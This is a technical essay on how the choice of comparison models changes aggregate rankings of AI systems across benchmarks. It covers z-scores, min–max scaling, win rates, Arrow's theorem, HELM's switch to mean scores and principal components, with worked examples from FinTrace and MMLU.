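| Highest-ranked system removed | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 |
| Human translations removed | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |

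The contrast fits the algebra. When all the systems appear in a batch in about equal numbers, its mean nearly cancels and only the SDs can change the order; otherwise, the mean affects some systems and not others. Removing the lowest-ranked system produced four changes and removing the highest-ranked produced none, which suggests that changes in the SDs had little effect for these systems, most of which were of similar quality.

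Removing a system also leaves less data, which could by itself make rankings less stable. Knowles therefore repeated the test with the human translations kept in, dividing their scores by numbers from 1.25 to 10 to simulate a worse system. The whole-document rankings again changed more often. In the 2020 English–German ranking, AFRL was originally ahead of PROMT_NMT, but not by a statistically significant margin. Dividing the human scores by 1.5 made AFRL significantly better, while dividing them by 2 made PROMT_NMT significantly better, even though both systems' own scores stayed the same.

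These counts overstate the practical damage because they include every change of order, and many changes were swaps between two systems with similar scores. Some changes affected the top of the ranking, though. In 2020, WMT had declared VolcTrans significantly better than every other Chinese–English system, but this advantage disappeared as the human scores fell.

This is no longer current practice. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional annotators mark the span of each error in a translation, with a more detailed scheme for two language pairs. The way work is assigned to annotators has also changed. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated many evaluations from almost 140,000 ratings. They strongly recommend giving one annotator all the systems'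 translations of the same text, which puts every system in the same pool. They only weakly recommend z-scores for each annotator, because standardising helped most in designs they advise against for other reasons.

Changing the set of systems can also change the ranking of the automatic metrics that score translations. Researchers judge a metric by how well its ranking of a pool of systems agrees with the human ranking. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, took 11 WMT datasets with 12 to 16 systems each, left out one system at a time, and compared the resulting rankings of metrics. Kendall's tau between these rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.67 to 0.89. Ignoring ties, this means that changing which system was left out reversed the order of between 6 and 17 per cent of pairs of metrics.

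The human score here is an unstandardised sum of penalties for adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning) and fluency (whether it reads naturally), so whichever varies more across the pool of systems has more influence on the total. Adequacy accounted for 23 per cent of the two variances combined in the 2021 English–German data and for more than 99 per cent in the 2024 Japanese–Chinese data. Shayegh and Kazemi developed a way to fix this share by giving the systems unequal weights. When they held it constant, leaving out a system still changed the ranking of metrics about as much as before. The balance between the two components was therefore not the main cause of the changes, and they did not establish what was. Stabilising the SDs of an index may therefore not stop its ranking from depending on the pool.

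### How much z-scores and ranks differ in ScoringBench

Landsgesell and colleagues rank 51 forecasting models in two ways. One averages each model's z-scores over 101 datasets, and the other averages its rank on each dataset, which ignores the size of the gaps between models' scores. They repeat this for 44 ways of scoring a forecast. The correlation between the two rankings averages about 0.97 and ranges from 0.81 to 0.99.

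That is close agreement, but models can still change rank. With 51 models and no ties, a correlation of 0.97 means that a model's two ranks typically differ by 3.6 places (the root mean square), and a correlation of 0.81 means 9 places. Much smaller gaps can separate the leading models. On the continuous ranked probability score, a common measure of forecast quality, the top two have mean ranks of 8.72 and 8.73, so almost any change of method could swap them.

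The comparison holds the pool fixed, so it doesn't test what happens when the pool changes. It does suggest that using the SDs, rather than ignoring them, doesn't drastically change the ranking. Changing the weights of a few datasets also matters less when there are 101 of them than it would in an index of three or four benchmarks.

### A recalculation with 2026 scores

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, publish a table that is suitable for testing a small index. They gave 13 language models 800 financial questions and access to 247 data tools, and scored each model on nine metrics in four groups. Treating metrics as benchmarks, this recalculation takes the metric listed first in each group:

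- tool-calling F1, from 0 to 1, which measures how well the model's choice of tools matches a reference solution;
- step efficiency, from 0 to 1, which measures how concise the model is compared with the reference;
- logical progression, a rating from 1 to 5 of whether the steps follow a sensible order;
- pass rate, which despite its name is a rating from 1 to 5 of whether the final answer is correct.

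Claude Sonnet 4.6, itself one of the 13 models, gave the two ratings. The indices below use either all 13 models as the pool or only the six with the highest overall scores in FinTrace.

| Model | Tool F1 | Step efficiency | Logical progression | Pass rate | Index, all 13 | Index, top six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.896 | 0.926 | 4.51 | 2.65 | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.804 | 0.966 | 3.71 | 3.00 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
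| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.799 | 0.879 | 4.04 | 2.65 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.810 | 0.735 | 3.76 | 2.36 | 0.39 | −0.29 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 0.729 | 0.773 | 3.35 | 2.04 | 0.06 | −1.07 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.749 | 0.700 | 3.22 | 2.26 | 0.04 | −1.06 |

Opus 4.6 ranks first with either pool, but its lead over GPT-5.4 grows from 0.06, close to a tie, to 0.52. Kimi 2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B swap fifth and sixth place, with about 0.01 between them with either pool. Opus gains so much because of the standard deviations.

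| Metric | Opus's lead over GPT-5.4 | SD, all 13 | SD, top six | Lead in SDs, all 13 | Lead in SDs, top six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool F1 | 0.092 | 0.200 | 0.053 | 0.46 | 1.73 |
| Step efficiency | −0.040 | 0.140 | 0.099 | −0.29 | −0.40 |
| Logical progression | 0.80 | 0.911 | 0.429 | 0.88 | 1.87 |
| Pass rate | −0.35 | 0.436 | 0.312 | −0.80 | −1.12 |

Dropping the seven weaker models divides the SD of tool F1 by almost four and halves that of logical progression. The SDs of the other two metrics fall by less than a third. Opus leads on exactly the two metrics that gain weight. A weak model can widen the spread of scores much more on one metric than on another. The weakest model, Qwen-3.5-9B, scores 0.109 on tool F1, far below every other model, and accounts for much of the spread on that metric. It has a perfect 1.000 on step efficiency because, as Cao and colleagues point out, such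 models call very few tools.

When one of the four metrics is dropped, the choice of pool can change which model ranks first. If the dropped metric is step efficiency or pass rate, Opus ranks first with either pool. If it is logical progression or tool F1, GPT-5.4 ranks first with all 13 models, but Opus ranks first with the top six. Without logical progression, GPT-5.4 leads by 0.21 in the full pool and trails by 0.07 in the small one. Without tool F1, it leads by 0.07 in the full pool and trails by 0.11 in the small one.

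The result also depends on how many metrics the index includes. With all nine, Opus ranks first in both pools because it beats GPT-5.4 on seven of them. FinTrace's own overall score, which needs no pool because it rescales each metric by its fixed range, also ranks Opus first.

### Testing whether a ranking depends on its pool

Anyone with the table of scores can check how much a ranking depends on the pool. The index without logical progression is a good test case because its leader is known to change with the pool.

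The quickest check is to leave out one model at a time, recalculate the means and SDs from the rest, and score every model on the new scale, including the one left out. Starting from the full pool, GPT-5.4 stays first in all 13 runs, with a lead of 0.14 to 0.26. It also stays first when any two models are left out. But removing the three weakest models puts Opus ahead by 0.04, and Opus stays ahead as the pool shrinks further, one model at a time, to the top six. Leaving out one model at a time can miss the ranking's dependence on a group of similar models, so it is worth also removing whole groups, such as all the small models or all the models from one developer.

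With the top six as the pool, the check gives a warning. Opus leads in five of the six runs, but GPT-5.4 leads by 0.12 in the run that leaves it out of the pool. GPT-5.4's pass rate is well above the others', so including it in the pool raises the SD of that metric and makes its own best result count for less.

Resampling covers many more combinations. The evaluator draws 13 models at random from the 13, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator recalculates the index for, say, a thousand such pools and reports how often each model ranks first. Qwen-3.5-9B is missing from about 35 per cent of these draws, and all three of the weakest models are missing from about 3 per cent, so the draws include pools like the one that put Opus ahead. The share of draws in which a model ranks first measures how stable its position is under this way of varying the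 pool, not the probability that it is best. The method treats the 13 models as a random sample, although they were not chosen at random, and it cannot include models that the evaluator never tested.

For two models and two benchmarks, the evaluator can compare the actual ratio of the SDs with the critical ratio instead of running a simulation. On tool F1 and pass rate alone, Opus ranks above GPT-5.4 if and only if the SD of pass rate is more than 3.80 (0.35/0.092) times that of tool F1. It is 2.18 times as large with all 13 models, so GPT-5.4 ranks higher, and 5.87 times as large with the top six, so Opus ranks higher. Neither ratio is very close to the critical ratio.

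A version of this works for more benchmarks if the evaluator varies one SD and holds the others fixed. In the index without logical progression, GPT-5.4's leads on step efficiency and pass rate add up to 1.09 SDs in the full pool. Opus leads by 0.092 on tool F1, so the two models would tie if the SD of tool F1 were 0.084. The actual SD is 0.200 in the full pool and 0.127 without Qwen-3.5-9B. The evaluator can then check whether any reasonable pool has an SD below 0.084, as the ten strongest models do, with an SD of 0.074.

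People who build country rankings have long treated such checks as part of the job. The Joint Research Centre (2005), in a guide that preceded the OECD handbook, tests the robustness of an index with uncertainty and sensitivity analysis. Uncertainty analysis varies the choices behind an index and records how much the results move, and sensitivity analysis works out how much of that movement comes from each choice. The guide's chapter on the subject has headings for data quality, normalisation and the inclusion or exclusion of individual indicators. It has no separate heading for the choice of countries, perhaps because a ranking of countries often has an obvious membership, such as the member states of the European Union. An index of AI models has no obvious membership, so its makers would need to vary the pool too.

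Varying several choices together matters because their effects can combine. In the FinTrace example, Opus ranks first when all four metrics are used, both in the full pool of 13 models and in the smaller pool. Dropping logical progression puts GPT-5.4 first in the full pool but leaves Opus first in the smaller one. An evaluator who kept all four metrics and tried only the smaller pool would have concluded that first place was stable.

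## Win rates, ranks and min–max scores

Min–max scaling and win rates both put benchmarks on a common scale without using standard deviations. Min–max scaling divides scores by the gap between the pool's best and worst. Win rates are based on how many models each model beats, regardless of margin. Under both methods, the order of two models can still depend on which other models are in the pool, but the models that affect it are not always the ones that affect it under z-scores.

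### Min–max scaling

Min–max scaling gives the pool's best model on a benchmark a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0, and places the others in proportion:

$$m=\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$$

The minimum cancels when we subtract one model's min–max score from another's, as the mean does with z-scores. The gap between models A and B on benchmark $k$ is $(a_k-b_k)/R_k$, where $R_k$ is the range of the pool's scores on that benchmark, so the benchmark's implicit weight is $1/R_k$ instead of $1/\sigma_k$. The condition for a reversal is the same as for z-scores, with ranges in place of SDs.

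In the six-model example, A ranks above B only if the second benchmark's range is more than 1.67 times the first's. With A to D in the pool, the ranges are 6 and 30 points, and A leads by 0.83 to 0.50. Adding E, which scores 40 and 5, widens the ranges to 50 and 45, and B leads by 0.94 to 0.89. Adding F changes neither score, because F's results of 50 and 5 lie within those ranges.

A new model therefore changes the other models' scores only if it sets a new highest or lowest score on some benchmark. Most models added to a large pool won't, so min–max scores are steadier than z-scores most of the time. But a model that does can have just as large an effect in a large pool as in a small one. Suppose a pool's scores run from 40 to 90 and a model with a software fault scores 0. The range grows from 50 to 90 points, and every lead on that benchmark shrinks by 44 per cent. Fixed limits, such as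 the score from random guessing and the maximum possible score, would avoid this.

### Mean win rate and Borda count

A model's win rate on a benchmark is the share of the other models that it beats. Its mean win rate is the average over all benchmarks. With $n$ models and $K$ benchmarks,

$$W_A=\frac{1}{K(n-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\text{number of models A beats on benchmark }k)$$

The Borda count, a voting rule, gives the last model on each benchmark 0 points, the next one 1 point, and so on up to $n-1$ for the best of $n$ models. If there are no ties, a model's points on a benchmark equal the number of models it beats there, so the Borda count, mean win rate and average rank all put the models in the same order. When models tie, the evaluator has to decide whether a tie counts as half a win or nothing, and the methods can then produce different orders.

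Units and outliers don't affect these rules. A model with a bank balance of $50,000 beats one with $6,000 by the same amount as a model with $6,001 would, provided no other model's balance falls between $6,000 and $50,000.

A newcomer with score $x_k$ on benchmark $k$ gives one extra win to every model that beats it. If A and B both beat it, or both lose to it, the gap between them stays the same. The gap changes only on benchmarks where the newcomer falls between them. Counted in wins, A's lead over B changes by

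$$(\text{benchmarks with }a_k>x_k>b_k)-(\text{benchmarks with }b_k>x_k>a_k)$$

Adding very weak models, which can distort z-score rankings, does not change the order of the stronger models by win rate. Models A to D all beat E and F on both benchmarks, so adding E and F gives each of the four the same number of extra wins. A leads B by 0.83 to 0.50 before E and F are added and by 0.90 to 0.70 after.

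Adding mid-scoring models can instead reverse the order by win rate. Suppose three versions of one model join A to D, each scoring 80 on benchmark 1 and between 43 and 47 on benchmark 2. A and B both beat them on benchmark 1, but only B, with 50 to A's 40, beats them on benchmark 2. A's wins rise from five to eight and B's from three to nine, so B now leads with a win rate of 0.75 to A's 0.67. Under min–max scaling A would have stayed ahead, because the score ranges would be 10 on benchmark 1 and 30 on benchmark 2.

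A developer could exploit this by entering a slightly weaker version of its own model. On benchmarks where the original beats a rival by a reasonable margin, the weaker version scores between them, so the original gains a win that the rival doesn't. If the rival is ahead, both models beat the weaker version and the difference in their wins stays the same.

Win rates also ignore the size of a lead. In the FinTrace pool of six models, with logical progression excluded, Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 0.07 on z-scores, but GPT-5.4 leads by 13 wins to 12.5 on win rates, counting a tie as half a win. Opus is 1.73 SDs ahead of GPT-5.4 on tool F1, but because only Gemini 3.1 Pro scores between them, Opus gets just two more wins than GPT-5.4 on that metric.

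### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to AI by treating each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. They call a benchmark suite ordinal if it uses only the order of the models on each task, and cardinal if it uses the scores themselves. Their version of the theorem is that no ordinal suite can satisfy all of these conditions:

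- Non-dictatorship: no single task always decides the final order.
- Pareto efficiency: if one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the order of two models depends only on which of them wins each task, whatever other models are in the pool.
- Universality: with at least three tasks and three models, the rule produces a ranking for every possible combination of task results.

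Mean win rate satisfies the other three conditions, so it must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Zhang and Hardt show this with a nine-task example in which adding a fourth model changes how mean win rate ranks the original three, even though their order on each task stays the same.

| Tasks | Order of three models, best first | Order with model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
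| 5 to 7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 8 and 9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Before model 4 joins, model 1 beats both others on four tasks and one other on two tasks, which makes ten wins. Model 2 also has ten, and model 3 has seven. Zhang and Hardt divide by the number of tasks times the number of models, so models 1 and 2 tie at 10/27. With model 4 in the pool, model 2 has 19 wins and model 1 has 16, so model 2 leads by 19/36 to 16/36. (The paper prints 17/36 for model 1, but the outcome is the same.)

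Adding model 4 breaks the tie in model 2's favour. Model 2 beats model 4 on all nine tasks, but model 1 loses to it on tasks 5 to 7 only, so model 2 gains three more wins than model 1. A developer could therefore benefit from entering a weaker version of its own model.

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover z-scores, because they use the sizes of the gaps between models. Z-scores violate IIA because their standard deviations come from the whole pool. A plain average of raw scores also uses the sizes of the gaps, but it satisfies IIA, since the order of two models depends only on their own scores. However, restating one benchmark's scores in cents instead of dollars can change that order.

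Arrow's theorem also limits an evaluator who tries to avoid both problems. Suppose a ranking rule must order A and B using only their own scores, and the order must stay the same when a benchmark's units or zero point change. Shifting and stretching the scale can turn a lead of 90 to 84 into a lead of 60 to 10, or into any other lead. The rule therefore can't use the size of the lead, only which model won on each benchmark. That makes it an ordinal rule, so the theorem applies. To keep IIA, an evaluator has to fix the scale of each benchmark in advance.

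### How far added models can move real rankings

Zhang and Hardt measured how badly win rates violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) on eleven existing suites. Three came from Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), seven from its counterpart for image generators, and one from a set of coding tests. For each suite, they took the top 20 per cent of models and ranked them by their win rates against each other. They then used a search algorithm to choose which of the remaining models to add, aiming to change that order as much as possible.

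In more than half of the suites, at least one leading model moved by half or more of the greatest possible distance. On one suite, which measures how attractive generated images look, the search reversed 40 per cent of the pairs of leading models. That suite has 26 models, so the top 20 per cent is about five models, and the search reversed four of their ten pairs. HELM's accuracy suite, by comparison, has 67 models and therefore 13 leading models.

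These figures come from pools chosen to change the result as much as possible. Adding all the weaker models, or a random selection of them, would probably have a smaller effect. The search may have missed worse cases, so the true maximum could be higher. Even so, the added models all ranked below the leaders, and nobody would have consulted them to decide which leader was best.

Zhang and Hardt designed a second experiment for suites that average raw scores, but it is also relevant to z-scores. They calculated what would happen if random answers replaced some of the correct answers in a task's answer key. This shrinks the differences between models on that task by a common factor, as dividing by a larger SD does. They then searched for the combination of factors that reordered the models most, so the results show how much a ranking can depend on the tasks' implicit weights.

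A search over task weights used the top 100 models and six tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. Even when no task could lose more than half its weight, the search reversed the order of 13 per cent of model pairs and moved one model about 45 places. A factor of two is modest compared with the change in FinTrace, where cutting the pool from 13 models to six changed the relative weights of tool F1 and pass rate by a factor of 2.7.

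Rankings on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older suites of language tests, were much more stable. The search reversed the order of only 11 per cent of model pairs on GLUE and 12 per cent on SuperGLUE, even though it could make some tasks count a hundred times as much as others. Models tend to rank in a similar order on all the tasks in these suites. Across the suites in both experiments, rankings were easier to change when the order of the models varied more between tasks. A suite with many unlike tasks measures more of what models can do, but its single ranking depends more on how the evaluator combines the results.

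The choice of comparison models can change a ranking even when nobody has searched for models that would change it. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked at HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For each subject, they took the 15 most accurate models with complete data and ranked them by their average rank on accuracy, time taken and output length, counting less time and shorter output as better. They then added one more model.

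In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. Llama 2 was then added, and it was less accurate than all 15 and came last overall. But it was faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5, which improved GPT-3.5's position relative to Claude. Claude dropped to fifth, behind both Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Gordienko and colleagues found reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects.

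This is a demanding test for a ranking because accuracy and speed often conflict, and with only three measures, a difference of one place on one of them can decide the overall order. A leaderboard that averages win rates over dozens of similar tests should be less fragile.

### When pairwise majority gives a ranking

Pairwise majority ranks A above B if A wins on more benchmarks than B does. No third model can affect that comparison. The method gives the same ranking as z-scores computed with only A and B in the pool, and like them it can produce cycles.

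Gordienko and colleagues found a cycle in MMLU's formal logic questions, where GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. They searched over sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. The nine-task example also contains a cycle, because model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five.

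Cycles are impossible when the measures' rankings have enough in common. Gordienko and colleagues use three conditions that each guarantee a proper ranking, though the first two also require an odd number of measures.

- Single-peaked: the models can be placed along a line so that each measure has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. A line from small to large models might work, if speed favours the small end and accuracy the large end.
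- Group-separable: any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that every measure ranks one group entirely above the other, although measures may disagree about which group is better.
- Distance-restricted: any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

On MMLU's questions about human aging, for instance, accuracy ranks a later version of GPT-4 first, an earlier version second and GPT-3.5 third. Time gives the opposite order. Length ranks the earlier GPT-4 first, GPT-3.5 second and the later GPT-4 third. Each measure ranks a different model first, but the rankings are single-peaked when the models are placed on a line with the earlier GPT-4 in the middle. The earlier GPT-4 beats each of the other models on two of the three measures, so it ranks first by pairwise majority, and GPT-3.5 ranks second.

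To see how common this is, Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of measures. At least one condition held in all 57 subjects for 46.5 per cent of these 3,486 combinations. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for pairwise majority to give a ranking, so it gave one in more than 46.5 per cent of cases. When they counted each subject separately, it gave a ranking in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for random rankings.

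Much of this agreement comes from measures that are nearly the same. HELM's four accuracy measures for MMLU differ mainly in how strictly an answer's format must match. Any three of them gave a ranking every time, but one accuracy measure combined with time and length did so in only 81 per cent of cases. The randomly chosen sets also had just three to five models each, and the conditions held less often in larger sets. A leaderboard with fifty models and very different benchmarks would be much more likely to contain a cycle.

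Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning problems, only four met any of the conditions, although 40 had no cycles. On another 21, one model beat every other even though some of the rest formed a cycle. When no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting a shortlist, the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it. This worked on 18 of the remaining 19 datasets. Pairwise majority can therefore often identify the best model even when a full ranking is impossible. Adding a model may still turn a winner into one member of a shortlist, but it can't change which of two existing models beats the other.

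### Resistance to training on the test

Researchers turned to voting rules partly because of the faults of plain averages. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin et al., 2022) proposed eight ranking procedures based on voting theory. MTEB, a leaderboard for models that turn text into numerical representations, now uses the Borda count. One argument for win rates is that they make a leaderboard harder to rig. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on a benchmark's questions, and *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculated how many benchmarks a developer would need to train on to reach first place.

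They assumed that training on a benchmark gives the model a perfect score on it and leaves its other scores unchanged. For each model on a leaderboard, they then found the smallest number of benchmarks it would need to be trained on to rank first. The table gives the median of this number over all models.

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
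| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

A typical model would have to cheat on 28 per cent of the MMLU subjects to rank first under the arithmetic mean, but on 78 per cent under mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, the figures are 54 and 92 per cent.

Suppose the leader averages 80 per cent across 20 benchmarks and another model scores 60 per cent on each. If models are ranked by mean score, the second model is 400 points behind in total. Training to a perfect score on one benchmark gains it 40 points, so it needs ten benchmarks to draw level. If models are ranked by win rate instead, suppose the leader beats 95 per cent of the other models on each benchmark and the second model beats half. The gap is then 0.45 per benchmark, or 9 in total, and a perfect score on one benchmark gains about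 0.5, so the second model needs 18 benchmarks. The arithmetic mean is even easier to raise this way if a model has a few very low scores, because each leaves room for a large gain.

The advantage is less clear for models already near the top, which have the most to gain. On MMLU, cheating on five subjects or fewer would put 14 per cent of models first under the arithmetic mean and 5 per cent under mean win rate, but that is only three models against one out of 22. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shares are 0.98 and 0.49 per cent, and pairwise majority does better than both, at 0.33 per cent.

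Gordienko and colleagues also keep the pool of models fixed, so they leave out another way to rig a win rate. A developer can enter weaker versions of its own model, which requires no training on test questions and would not affect a ranking by arithmetic mean. This is easy on leaderboards that accept public uploads. The 4,507 models in the BIG-Bench Hard data came from 718 developer accounts, an average of more than six each. The case for win rates is therefore strongest when the evaluator chooses the models.

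### Why HELM moved to mean scores

HELM's leaderboards used mean win rate at first and later abandoned it. *HELM Lite*, by Liang, Mai and colleagues, introduced a leaderboard in late 2023 with tests ranging from school mathematics to translation. Each test had its own measure of accuracy, and the team considered it dubious to average different measures. They chose mean win rate because it has a clear meaning even when the measures use different units. They acknowledged that it "depends on the full set of models in the comparison set" and means little for one model on its own.

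HELM Capabilities, a newer leaderboard of 22 models on five benchmarks, ranked models by mean score instead of win rate. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which runs HELM, said it made the switch in March 2025 because win rates depend on which models are compared and can change with tiny differences in score (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Four of the five benchmarks already had scores from 0 to 1. The fifth, a dialogue test, had ratings from 1 to 10, which the center rescaled to 0 to 1 using 1 and 10 as fixed limits.

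Both reasons apply to HELM Long Context, a leaderboard from September 2025 that tests models on very long documents. Stanford CRFM published its scores on all five tasks, so readers can calculate the win rates that it no longer reports. The table counts a tie as half a win. The last column leaves out the two Llama 4 models, the only ones with publicly downloadable weights.

| Model | Mean score | Mean win rate, all 11 models | Mean win rate, 9 closed models |
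|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 0.920 | 0.950 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 0.650 | 0.688 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 0.670 | 0.675 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 0.720 | – |

GPT-4.1 is first by every method. But Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 mini, second and fifth by win rate, swap places when the mean score decides. And Palmyra X5 has a higher win rate than GPT-4.1 mini among all 11 models but a lower one among the nine closed models. Someone who had ruled out open models would see a different order for these two only because the table no longer listed the open ones. Their mean scores stay the same. (If a tie counts as no win at all, the two are level in the full pool, and GPT-4.1 mini still leads in the smaller one.)

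Win rates and ranks are also sensitive to small differences. On one task with only 100 questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.216, Llama 4 Maverick 0.215 and GPT-4.1 0.214, and each gap of 0.001 lowers a model by one place. On another task, GPT-4.1 mini leads Maverick by 0.09. That gap is 90 times as large, but it affects a win rate more only if other models happen to score in between.

Mean scores give more weight to benchmarks with a wide spread of scores, which is why HELM originally adopted win rates. These implicit weights stay the same whichever models are compared, but nobody chose them deliberately. On the long-document leaderboard, scores for summarising a novel run only from 0.110 to 0.176, while those for one of the question-answering tasks run from 0.35 to 0.70. A model's rank among the 11 therefore depends about five times as much on its position within the second range as within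 the first. On HELM Capabilities, Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.674, which Stanford CRFM attributed mainly to its high score on a single mathematics benchmark.

The choice of rule matters less when one model leads on almost every benchmark. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) also ranked models by mean score, and the top model, Arabic.AI's LLM-X, had the highest score on six of the seven benchmarks.

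Gordienko and colleagues argue that resistance to rigging should also count in this choice, which favours the rule that HELM gave up. HELM is unlikely to revisit the question. According to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained HELM since 1 June 2026, and its leaderboards will receive no new evaluations. The win rates on its older leaderboards should therefore no longer change as new models are released, but they compare each model only with the others HELM tested before evaluations ended.

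## Principal components and the measurement of general capability

A z-score index puts benchmark scores on a common scale and weights every benchmark equally. Principal component analysis (PCA) also starts from z-scores, but it weights each benchmark by how its scores correlate with those on the other benchmarks across the pool. Researchers often treat the result as a measure of general capability, a single ability behind a model's scores on many different tests. The pool affects this measure because it determines both the SD of each benchmark and the correlations between benchmarks.

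### Calculating the first principal component

The calculation has four steps.

1. Convert every score to a z-score.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of benchmarks. With z-scores, this is the product of a model's two z-scores, averaged over the pool. It is 1 if every model has the same z-score on both, 0 if there is no linear relation, and negative if models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.
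3. Find the weights that make the weighted sum of z-scores vary as much as possible across the pool. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise doubling every weight would always increase the variance. This weighted sum is the first principal component.
4. Multiply each model's z-scores by the weights and add the results to get its component score.

If $R$ is the table of correlations and $v$ the list of weights, step 3 amounts to solving

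$$Rv=\lambda_1 v$$

for the largest possible $\lambda_1$, which is also the variance of the component scores. Each of the $K$ benchmarks has a variance of 1 after standardisation, so the component accounts for a share $\lambda_1/K$ of the total variance.

The gap between models A and B is then

$$G_A-G_B=\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k\,\frac{a_k-b_k}{\sigma_k}$$

A raw point on benchmark $k$ therefore has an implicit weight of $v_k/\sigma_k$, and changing the pool can change both $v_k$ and $\sigma_k$. If all the $v_k$ are positive, a model that dominates another still ranks above it.

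With only two benchmarks, the weights are always the same size. If the correlation is positive, they also have the same sign, and the component ranks models exactly as average z-scores do. If it is negative, the signs are opposite, and the component measures how much better a model does on one benchmark than on the other.

Both cases occur in the six-model example. Among models A to D, the correlation between the benchmarks is −0.40, and the first component measures the difference between the two scores and accounts for 70 per cent of the variance. Adding the weak models E and F raises the correlation to 0.81, and the first component becomes an average of the two scores that accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. An evaluator would therefore find strong evidence of a general capability after testing all six models, but no sign of one after testing only A to D.

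### When the correlations change the order

With three or more benchmarks, the first component gives most weight to those that correlate strongly with the rest, and it can give a benchmark no weight. In the example of the dean who rates staff, teaching and administration had a correlation of 0.7 and publications were unrelated to either. The first component of those three measures is the average of teaching and administration, with no weight on publications.

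A change in the correlations between benchmarks can reverse the order of two models even if the SDs stay the same. Suppose three benchmarks all correlate at 0.8 with one another, so their weights are equal. Model A leads B by 0.4 SDs on each of benchmarks 1 and 2 and trails by 1 SD on benchmark 3, so B is ahead. If a new pool lowers benchmark 3's correlations with the other two to 0.3, its weight falls to 0.61 times theirs. A's combined lead of 0.8 now outweighs a deficit of 0.61, and A moves ahead, although an average of z-scores would still put B first.

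In practice the weights are often close to equal. For the six leading FinTrace models and the four metrics used earlier, they range from 0.48 to 0.51, and the component ranks the models in the same order as their average z-scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied PCA to the scores of 19 language models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. The weights ranged from 0.44 to 0.46; equal weights would each be 0.45.

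Krakauer also tested how much a single model affects the component, by leaving out one model at a time and measuring the angle between the old and new weights. The angle averaged 1.9 degrees. It was largest for DeepSeek V3, at 5.6 degrees, which is equivalent to a typical change of about 10 per cent in each weight. On a set of four benchmarks that excluded the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond, no model moved the component by more than 0.2 degrees. Changes in the SDs could easily matter more than these changes in the weights, because adding a model 3 SDs from the mean to 18 others raises a benchmark's SD by 18 per cent.

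### Range restriction

Correlations shrink when a pool contains only models of similar ability. Suppose that in the full pool, z-scores on benchmarks X and Y have a correlation of $r$. A model's score on Y is then $r$ times its score on X plus some scatter, and the scatter has a variance of $1-r^2$. If the evaluator keeps only models within a narrow band on X, the SD of X falls to a fraction $u$ of its original value. The part of Y's variance that follows X shrinks to $r^2u^2$, but the scatter stays as large as before. The new correlation is

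$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

If the correlation is 0.8 and the spread is halved, $r'$ is 0.55. Conversely, if the correlation is 0.55 among leading models and adding weaker ones doubles the spread on X, the correlation rises to 0.8. The formula assumes a linear relation between the benchmarks with the same scatter everywhere, which is doubtful for benchmarks with many scores near 0 or 100 per cent.

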